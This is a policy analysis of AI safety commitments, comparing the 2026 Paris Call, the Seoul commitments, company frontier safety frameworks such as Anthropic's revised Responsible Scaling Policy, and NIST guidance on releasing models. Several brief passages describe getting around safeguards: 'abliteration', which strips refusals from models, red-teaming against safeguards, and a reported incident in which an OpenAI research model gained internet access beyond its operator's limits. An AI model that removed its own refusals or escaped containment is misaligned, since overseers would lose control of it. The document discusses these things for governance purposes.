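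The New Delhi summit of February 2026 drew official delegations from more than 80 countries. Its declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, including one on widening access to AI resources. The United States and China both backed the declaration this time. Companies voluntarily promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. The improved testing could reveal faults that tests in English miss, but neither promise limits what a company may release. CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, titled its account *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

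Governments had another opportunity in June 2026, when about a dozen technology executives had lunch with G7 leaders in Évian, France. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international standards, while OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international forum for testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that "no binding commitments emerged".

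### The Paris Call

President Macron returned to the subject on 9 November 2026, at a meeting at the Élysée Palace with about 50 participants, many of them on video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which addresses frontier risks much more directly than the Paris statement of 2025 and mentions both dangerous misuse and loss of control.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Synthesia, Sakana AI and Domyn). The declaration was open to further signatures. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the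 United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI.

This discrepancy matters less than who did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

**Shutdown.** In the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers committed to put in place reliable ways of shutting down any model "within their control", even one that is still in training or that only their own staff use. By including internal use, the commitment goes further than the 2023 White House promises on testing and reporting, which applied only to public releases.

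The companies promised to have a way to stop a model but did not say when they would use it. The words "within their control" also exclude copies of a model that other people have downloaded. This exclusion is hard to avoid, but it is a serious limit because Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs both publish model weights. The developers only "acknowledge the risk" of people removing safeguards from such models. The declaration mentions "abliteration", a technique for editing a model so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

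Developers committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also committed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Because of these qualifications, a company that already lets some outsiders test some models could probably comply without changing anything. Developers also did not commit to having the evaluation done before release.

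In another, potentially stronger passage, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities", under their oversight and with independent evaluation. If an authority adopted a standard that prohibited releasing models above some level of risk, the companies would already have promised to obey it. The word "recognized" might even cover a voluntary standard that an authority had endorsed. Until an authority sets such a limit, the passage does not stop any release, and the promise adds little where a standard is already law.

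**Shared information.** Governments, researchers and developers agreed to build a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. This would help because companies now test their models in different ways and their results are often hard to compare. The language on incidents is more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious cyber and control incidents, and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Governments also committed to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

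CeSIA objected that the declaration lacks force, Stanciuc reported. The text sets no shared limits on risk. Two signatories could run the same test on equally dangerous models and get the same result, yet one could release its model and the other withhold it without either breaking its commitments.

CeSIA had made a related complaint about the EU's AI Act in *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seat belts"). It pointed out that a manufacturer cannot sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, while developers of AI models assess themselves against thresholds of "acceptable risk" that they chose. The comparison is a little unfair to the Paris Call, because engineers know much more about how pressure cookers fail, and governments would need common tests before they could apply a common limit. But common tests would not determine what that limit should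 be, and the signatories did not set a date for deciding it.

Scott (2026) noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments or how effective they could be without the United States and China.

### How the texts compare

| Text | Release condition | Outside check | Reporting | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
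| Canada's code, September 2023 | Needed mitigations in place before deployment, as judged by the company | Third-party audit before release, for public systems | Capabilities, limitations and a description of training data, for public systems | None |
| Hiroshima code, October 2023, with OECD reporting from 2025 | General bar on systems that pose substantial risks, as judged by the company | Independent testing recommended | Public reports on models, plus optional filings with the OECD | None |
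| Company policies for Bletchley, October 2023 | Whatever each company wrote | Whatever each company wrote | The policy itself | None |
| Bletchley testing statement, November 2023 | None | Government testing before and after release, on terms still to be arranged | No specific duty to publish results | None |
| New Delhi company promises, February 2026 | None | None | Aggregated data on use | None |
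| Paris Call, November 2026 | None of its own, but a promise to obey standards that national authorities set or recognise | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Capabilities, limitations and known risks, with incident reporting still to be developed | None |

Canada obtained the clearest promise of an outside check before release, but from a group that includes few frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call, whose wording on outside evaluation is much looser. This may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if companies sign more readily when a promise requires little of them.

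### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to take the question to the G20, a larger group that includes both the United States and China. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported this aim on the day of the Paris Call, and the UK Prime Minister's Office gave more detail on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

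The compact is a proposal that covers similar subjects to the Paris Call, so its main contribution might be to bring in the governments that stayed out of that agreement. It would be difficult to get them to accept independent checks, and a text acceptable to all of the G20 could easily be vaguer than the Paris Call. The outcome also matters for British law, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a domestic AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

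## Which promise tells a company not to release a model?

The clearest promise not to release a dangerous model is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The first sixteen companies to make them were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), last updated in February 2025, lists four that joined later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI are Chinese, so the group includes companies from outside the United States and its allies.

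### The promise made in Seoul

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has three outcomes:

1. Companies identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models.
2. Companies are accountable for doing so, and assign people and resources to the work.
3. Companies are open with outsiders about their approach, except where openness would increase risk or give away too much commercially sensitive information.

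Under the first outcome, companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Each company must set these thresholds at the point where a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. It must also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If a model reaches a threshold, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold.

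The Hiroshima code did not define "substantial" risks. At Seoul, each company agreed to write down in advance which risks it would consider intolerable, so outsiders could compare its decisions with its own standard. The promise also covers models that only a company's staff use, because it includes the word "develop".

However, the company controls every step. It sets the thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate". It then measures how close its model is to them and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, describes the thresholds as the points at which a company itself would deem a risk intolerable. A careless company could set them so high that no model would reach them. Even careful companies have a conflict of interest, because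 finding that a model is too dangerous might prevent its launch.

The Seoul commitments therefore meet the first two parts of the four-part test, since they apply to frontier models and name a condition for not releasing them. They fail the other two, because nobody outside the company judges whether that condition is met and the text sets no penalty for ignoring it.

Governments planned to help set the limits. At the end of the summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for models that could help people build biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The Paris summit that followed produced none. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argued that government, academia and civil society should determine and oversee the thresholds, because the risks fall on everyone. Companies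 know their models best, which is a good reason to involve them in the measurement, but that knowledge doesn't give them special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

### From promise to procedure

Companies carry out the Seoul promise through their frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before the summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. In the usual procedure, which Mythos 5.1 went through, the company names a dangerous level of capability, tests for it, adds the safeguards its policy requires, and has executives or a committee sign off. METR found that policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after it, using methods meant to draw out the model's full capabilities.

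These levels describe capability, while the Seoul promise is about risk. A true risk threshold would limit the harm that remains likely after safeguards. For example, a company might refuse to release a model that added more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack killing 1,000 people. Companies can test a model's knowledge of virology, but they have very little evidence for estimating such a probability, so they mostly use capability levels.

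This makes the testing easier but the safeguards much harder to judge. The company knows when it needs safeguards but hasn't said how much risk may remain once it has added them. OpenAI's standard requires it to have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, describes the level of assurance required of the safeguards against misuse as very unclear.

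### A worked example: biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, contains the two thresholds that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.1, one for known biological and chemical weapons and one for new ones.

The first difficulty is that test results can be ambiguous. In a post explaining its February rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them did not show that the risk was high either, because someone who gets correct answers from a model may still fail at the laboratory work. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

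When tests cannot rule out that a model has reached the threshold, Anthropic treats the model as if it has, as happened with Mythos 5.1. The model then needs the protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, exemptions from the classifiers for trusted users, monitoring of real attempts at misuse, rewards for finding weaknesses, and security for the model's weights.

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts write the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern Anthropic. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other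 companies' models already pose similar risks. The officer also approves relevant deployment decisions between reports.

Treating doubt as a reason for caution works well here because the safeguards already exist and, according to Anthropic, their cost is reasonable. The threshold for new weapons is a harder case. For models that reach it, the policy lists in separate columns what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do and what Anthropic itself plans to do.

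The policy recommends that companies across the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced groups could not reliably defeat their safeguards or steal their models. That would probably require security at about level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its findings with policymakers. So if the tests of Mythos 5.1 had been inconclusive about new weapons, the policy would not have required Anthropic to hold the model back.

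### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. In the 2023 version, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what other companies did.

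Anthropic removed this promise on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the latter that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason was competition. If one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

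Anthropic also gave practical reasons. It said that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade governments and rivals to act, that US politics had turned against regulation, and that some of the safeguards it had envisaged might be impossible for one company to build. It cited RAND, which judged the highest of its five security levels "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the safeguards for future models loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

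That last point is to Anthropic's credit, because a company that quietly weakens its definitions is harder to catch than one that announces it is dropping a promise. But the argument from competition is weakened by Anthropic's acknowledgment, in the same document, that the situation in which it paused and less careful rivals moved ahead "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected that keeping it would put the company at too great a disadvantage, which is when outsiders would have wanted the promise to hold.

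According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Some said that no AI company's safety commitments were now worth anything. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic could not.

Anthropic did keep two conditional promises to delay development and deployment. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated research:

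- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that the catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

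Neither applies if Anthropic is level with a careless competitor. Pausing would hurt the company most in that situation, which is probably also the most dangerous one, since both companies would have a reason to hurry. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, and the current policy adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. A company always has that freedom, so the clarification adds no duty.

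The revision is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise, which has no exception for competitors. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets each company choose its own thresholds, and that it may judge a risk tolerable when holding back would leave the world less safe. But that reading would leave the words "at all" with very little meaning.

### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

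The new policy soon faced a test over AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic reaches this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. The policy works through what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. Progress is then

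3 × 3 = 9-fold in one year, and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in two.

To double the pace, developers would have to achieve the 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. It could therefore also maintain, in a system card dated the day before, that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Acting on a forecast is sensible here because test results show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened.

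Outsiders can check very little of this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its public report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been reached by then. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

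Reaching the threshold obliges Anthropic to take several measures and report on its progress. Its plans include ambitious security research, central records of all critical AI development, and using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. But the policy does not require Anthropic to stop, and a duty to delay would depend on clear evidence about competitors' unreleased models, which is difficult to get.

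Even the duty to obtain an outside review is uncertain. It applies to heavily redacted reports that cover a "highly capable" model, and Anthropic has said that this threshold has been met without naming a model that meets it. The company told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in late November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed and argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible to allow time for an international agreement. Amodei's condition for stopping depends on what the company believes about AI in general, so no test result for a particular model would trigger it.

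### How five frameworks compare

In April 2025, before Anthropic made a similar allowance for competitors, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to make sure that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions make the clause considerably better than a blanket exception, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

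In March 2025, METR compared the policies of 12 companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Companies often revise their frameworks, so each row below gives the date of the version it describes.

| Framework | Thresholds named | Condition for halting | Outside review | If a competitor releases first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known and new chemical or biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards | Required for heavily redacted reports on "highly capable" models | The duty to delay may never arise, or may end |
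| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | No deployment at "High", and no unprotected development at "Critical", until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risk | At OpenAI's discretion | OpenAI may adjust its requirements, under stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cybersecurity; AI research; manipulation; misalignment | No general release until a company body accepts the case for safety | At the company's discretion | Adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
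| Meta, February 2025 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological | No release at "high" risk; development stops at "critical" risk | Experts help to devise scenarios but do not approve releases | No express exception, but see below |
| xAI, August 2025 | Malicious use; loss of control | Deployment only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests | Not a condition of release | No express exception |

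Meta's halt condition looks like the firmest, but its thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a competitor had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model didn't meet the threshold and release it without invoking any exception. xAI's condition is the easiest to check because it is a number, but that number measures how often the model refuses. It is little help in judging what someone could do with the model after getting around the refusals.

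No framework in the table gives an outside reviewer the power to block a release.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have changed their frameworks too. *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, an early critique, objected that the company had put off deciding which safeguards each capability level would need, possibly until after a model had reached that level. DeepMind's later versions match safeguards to levels. In April 2025, however, OpenAI narrowed part of its framework by removing persuasion from the risks it tracks most closely. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticised the narrower coverage and warned that OpenAI's own list of changes was incomplete.

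### Does a promise still bind if the company can rewrite it?

A company can change its frontier safety framework on its own, whereas a person who makes a promise ordinarily needs the recipient's consent to cancel it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version with a list of changes, but it may do so on the day the version takes effect, so it need not warn the public beforehand.

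There are good reasons to let companies revise their policies. A developer writing in 2023 could not have known which tests would still be informative in 2026, and a company that had to follow an obsolete policy might waste effort. But it can be hard to tell whether a revision is a useful correction or just convenient for the company.

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy, and it made several of the changes around the time a requirement would have affected it. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had finished an evaluation three days after its three-month deadline. Its new version extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter interval led to rushed testing. On 14 May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. It argued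 that criminals were more likely to get around the model's safeguards than to steal its weights. Both explanations are reasonable, but the timing makes it difficult for an outsider to know how much they influenced the changes.

Other revisions made the threshold for new weapons harder to meet in one way and easier in another. Before May 2026, a model crossed it if it could significantly help an expert-backed team make something far worse than COVID-19. Now the model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists, but the weapon need only be comparable to COVID-19.

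The threshold for automated research is the best evidence that Anthropic does not simply move a threshold whenever it gets close. The company rewrote the threshold's definition in April and again in July 2026, and still declared in November that it had met it. But by then it had removed the general duty to pause, so the admission had much smaller consequences than it would have had under the 2025 policy.

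A revisable promise still has some force. Until the company changes it, employees can cite it in internal arguments, and at Anthropic they can report violations through a formal channel. Changing it also attracts attention, as the reaction in February 2026 showed. These pressures may stop a company from casually ignoring its policy, but they are weak protection if its leaders decide that the policy has become too expensive. Anthropic could make its promises firmer by applying any weaker version only to models it starts training after that version is published, or by requiring the trust's consent to such a change, but its policy currently does neither.

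## What does the NIST risk management framework ask of a developer?

NIST published the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework in January 2023, six months before the first White House commitments. A company can't rewrite it, as it can its own frontier safety framework. NIST advises organisations to decide whether each AI system should go ahead, and to stop if the risk is unacceptable. But each organisation chooses how much risk it will accept, so two companies can follow the framework and make opposite decisions about the same model.

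### Origin and scope

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it applies to a bank that screens loan applications with AI as well as to OpenAI. Congress ordered the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST then held three workshops and took public comments on a concept paper and two drafts.

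NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. It also lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness, and acknowledges that they can conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make a system less accurate when data is scarce.

### The four functions

The framework's core lists 72 outcomes, which NIST calls subcategories, under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Each outcome describes something that should be true of the organisation or its AI system, and the organisation works out how to achieve it.

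| Function | Purpose | Examples of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Govern (19 outcomes) | Set up rules and responsibilities | Executives take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI (2.3). Procedures determine how much risk management is needed, given the organisation's risk tolerance (1.3). |
| Map (18) | Understand what the system is for and whom it could affect | The organisation decides and documents its risk tolerances (1.5). It estimates the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad (5.1). |
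| Measure (22) | Test the system and track its risks | Independent assessors, or internal experts who were not front-line developers, take part in regular assessments (1.3). Tests show that the system is safe and its remaining risk is within the tolerance (2.6). |
| Manage (13) | Act on the results | The organisation determines whether development or deployment should proceed (1.1). It can switch off a system that behaves in ways inconsistent with its intended use (2.4). |

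Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 fits the framework's four functions fairly well. Making executives responsible for the decision belongs under govern, identifying biological weapons as a danger under map, running the virology tests under measure, and adding classifiers under manage.

NIST expects most organisations to begin with govern and map, and to repeat the process as a system changes. But they may carry out the functions in any order and apply only some of the outcomes. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist". An online Playbook suggests practical steps for each outcome, which are also voluntary.

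### What NIST advises about release

NIST's strongest advice, in a passage on setting priorities, is that if a system presents "unacceptable negative risk levels", the organisation should safely stop developing and deploying it until it can manage the risks well enough. NIST's examples are imminent significant harm, severe harm that is already occurring, and the presence of catastrophic risks. Because the advice covers development, it also applies to models that only a company's staff can use. NIST published it eight months before Anthropic issued the first frontier safety framework.

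The functions also cover the release decision. After mapping the risks, an organisation should know enough to make an initial "go/no-go decision" on whether to design, develop or deploy the system. If it proceeds, it measures the risks and then decides, under Manage 1.1, whether the system's "development or deployment should proceed".

In the NIST framework, test results feed into a decision that executives are responsible for. The White House promises contained no formal process like this.

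Under Manage 1.1, an organisation should decide whether to proceed with an AI system, but no particular test result requires it to stop. It may reduce, avoid or accept a high-priority risk, or transfer it to someone else. If it accepts some risk, it should document the remaining risk to the system's buyers and users.

The framework therefore passes the first two parts of the four-part test, because it covers every AI system and names a condition for stopping. It fails the third because the organisation itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, and can use internal experts from another team instead of outside assessors. It fails the fourth because NIST cannot penalise anyone for ignoring its advice.

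### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". Organisations should follow any limits that laws, regulators or their industries have already set, and define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves where there are none.

The following example is invented. Companies A and B are each deciding whether to release the same model. Both send it the same 1,000 harmful requests, and it complies with 20 of them:

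20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%.

Company A has set its tolerance at 1% and Company B at 5%. Both wrote down their figures before testing, had experts from outside the development team check the results, and left the decision to their chief executives. With a result of 2%, A withholds the model and B releases it, and both have followed the framework.

More precise measurement probably wouldn't settle the matter. If the 1,000 requests are a fair sample, the true rate is likely between about 1.2% and 3.1%, which is above A's limit and below B's.

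The percentage is also a poor guide to harm. If people sent the model a million such requests a month, it would comply with about 20,000. B's limit might be reasonable if they were asking for insulting jokes, but if they were asking how to make a nerve agent, even A's limit would allow 10,000 dangerous answers a month. NIST's definition of risk includes severity, but the framework gives no figure that either company could use to tell that its limit was too high.

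B's limit is not far-fetched, since xAI's framework of August 2025 set the same one for restricted requests.

Company A could still find a way to release the model. It could add a filter that blocks 60% of the harmful answers, which would bring the rate within its tolerance:

2% × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8%.

The company could instead raise its tolerance to 3%. NIST expects tolerances to change over time. Because the framework's functions can be carried out in any order, a company could choose its figure after seeing the test results. It should document the figure but does not have to publish it, so outsiders might never find out about the change.

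### Guidance on generative AI and misuse

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and industries through documents called profiles. The most important for chatbots is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1). Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024) reported that NIST issued the final version on 26 July 2024. The profile covers twelve risks, including false statements that a model presents confidently and information about chemical and biological weapons, and proposes actions for managing them. NIST (2025) described the profile's purpose as helping organisations choose what "best aligns with their goals and priorities". The profile describes risks much more specifically than the framework does, but each organisation still decides how much risk to tolerate.

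On the same day, NIST released the first draft of guidelines on the misuse of dual-use foundation models, the large general models that Executive Order 14110 covered. This document, NIST AI 800-1, is the closest NIST has come to writing a frontier safety framework. The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven objectives, which together describe a process like this:

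1. Before training, the developer studies similar models to predict what the new one will be able to do. It describes who might misuse it, what steps they would have to complete, and which of those steps the model could help with.
2. It plans safeguards for each dangerous capability.
3. It protects the weights from theft.
4. It tests the model, starting with cheap automated tests and moving to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Red-teamers then try to get around the safeguards.
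5. It makes decisions about deployment based on how well the safeguards work.
6. It watches for misuse and responds to it.
7. It discloses how it manages these risks.

The red-teaming advice covers much of what is missing from the White House promises. Developers should consider how independent the testers are and whether they have conflicting incentives. They should give testers at least as much information as an attacker would have, and make the task easier if testers have less time or money than a real attacker. They should also consider every level of access an attacker might get, including direct access to the weights.

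The draft also says that if a model's safety depends on keeping it confidential, and the developer learns that the risk of theft has increased, the developer should "adjust or halt further development" until it has dealt with the problem. The draft gives no equally clear instruction for when tests show that a model can help make weapons.

The draft tells developers to consider risk "in the context of organizational risk tolerances" and says a tolerance may change if a model's expected benefits increase. It also focuses on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, including other companies' models. This is sensible for judging one release, but if several developers each compare their model with the last one released, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk becomes large.

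Outside groups influenced the second draft. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) had asked NIST, in comments on the first, to reorganise the objectives around the stages of a product's life, from assessments before training to incident analysis. The second draft still had seven objectives but included a diagram matching them to those stages. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI development, said NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

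NIST released the second draft, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in January 2025, days before President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for such guidelines. NIST invited comments until 15 March but had not published a final version by December 2025, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *updated guidelines on managing misuse risk for dual-use foundation models*.

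### The newer documents

NIST's work in 2025 and 2026 has focused on security, infrastructure, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and evaluation methods. Its newest publications use "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged. The framework has also kept its name.

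| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0, January 2023 | Any AI system | Final, but under revision |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), July 2024 | Generative AI | Final |
| AI 800-1, January 2025 | Misuse of dual-use models | Second draft |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity and AI | Preliminary draft |
| Control overlays | Security controls for AI systems | Discussion draft |
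| Critical infrastructure profile, April 2026 | Energy, water, transport and similar services | Concept note |
| Key practices on incidents, October 2026 | Agents that misbehave in training or testing | Version 1.0 |
| IR 8621, November 2026 | Findings of a workshop on incidents | Final |
| SP 2400-102, November 2026 | Attacks on AI systems, especially agents | Draft, with comments due by 18 December 2026 |
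| SP 2400-801, November 2026 | Measuring how much a model helps people | Draft, with comments due by 22 February 2027 |

**Cybersecurity and infrastructure.** According to KPMG, the draft Cyber AI Profile has three parts: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and stopping attackers who use AI. NIST intends organisations to use it alongside the main framework. The critical infrastructure profile is at an earlier stage. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explained that the profile would suggest practices for operators in sectors such as energy and water. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017) page, updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the profile as a concept note. Both profiles could affect which AI products an operator is willing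 to buy, but they have little to do with whether a developer releases a model.

NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. Schlenoff pointed out in a keynote that year that no consensus standards for agents existed yet. In November 2026, NIST (2026) published a draft that classifies attacks on AI systems and includes a new index of attacks on agents. The draft gives engineers a common vocabulary that later standards could use.

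The most practical of these documents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks its operator's limits. The September 2026 incident in which an OpenAI research model gained access to the internet would fit this description.

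The three agencies recommend ten practices. Developers should monitor agents for unexpected activity, preserve evidence, shut down anything undesired, and notify the government. They should also verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume. This last practice is a kind of stop rule for work inside the company before any release, but it is voluntary and applies only after something has gone wrong. More than 400 people took part in a NIST workshop on incidents in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that future work includes updating its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and exploring new resources for model developers.

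Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Developers who cannot get the data cannot train their models on the answers. On 24 November, the agency released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, which Anthropic had trouble measuring for biological weapons. Good guidance could make test results easier to interpret and compare between companies, though each company would still decide how much uplift was too much.

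The documents most relevant to the release of a frontier model are AI 800-1 and the uplift guidance, and neither is final.

### What did the AI Action Plan change?

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The House Science Committee (2026) described the plan's three pillars (innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security) as a way to advance American dominance in AI. In the plan, the White House told NIST to remove three subjects from its risk management framework: climate change, misinformation, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

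NIST announced on its website in August 2026 that it was revising the framework. The new version had apparently not appeared by 10 November, when Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026) checked a set of controls for organisations adopting AI against the 72 outcomes of the original version.

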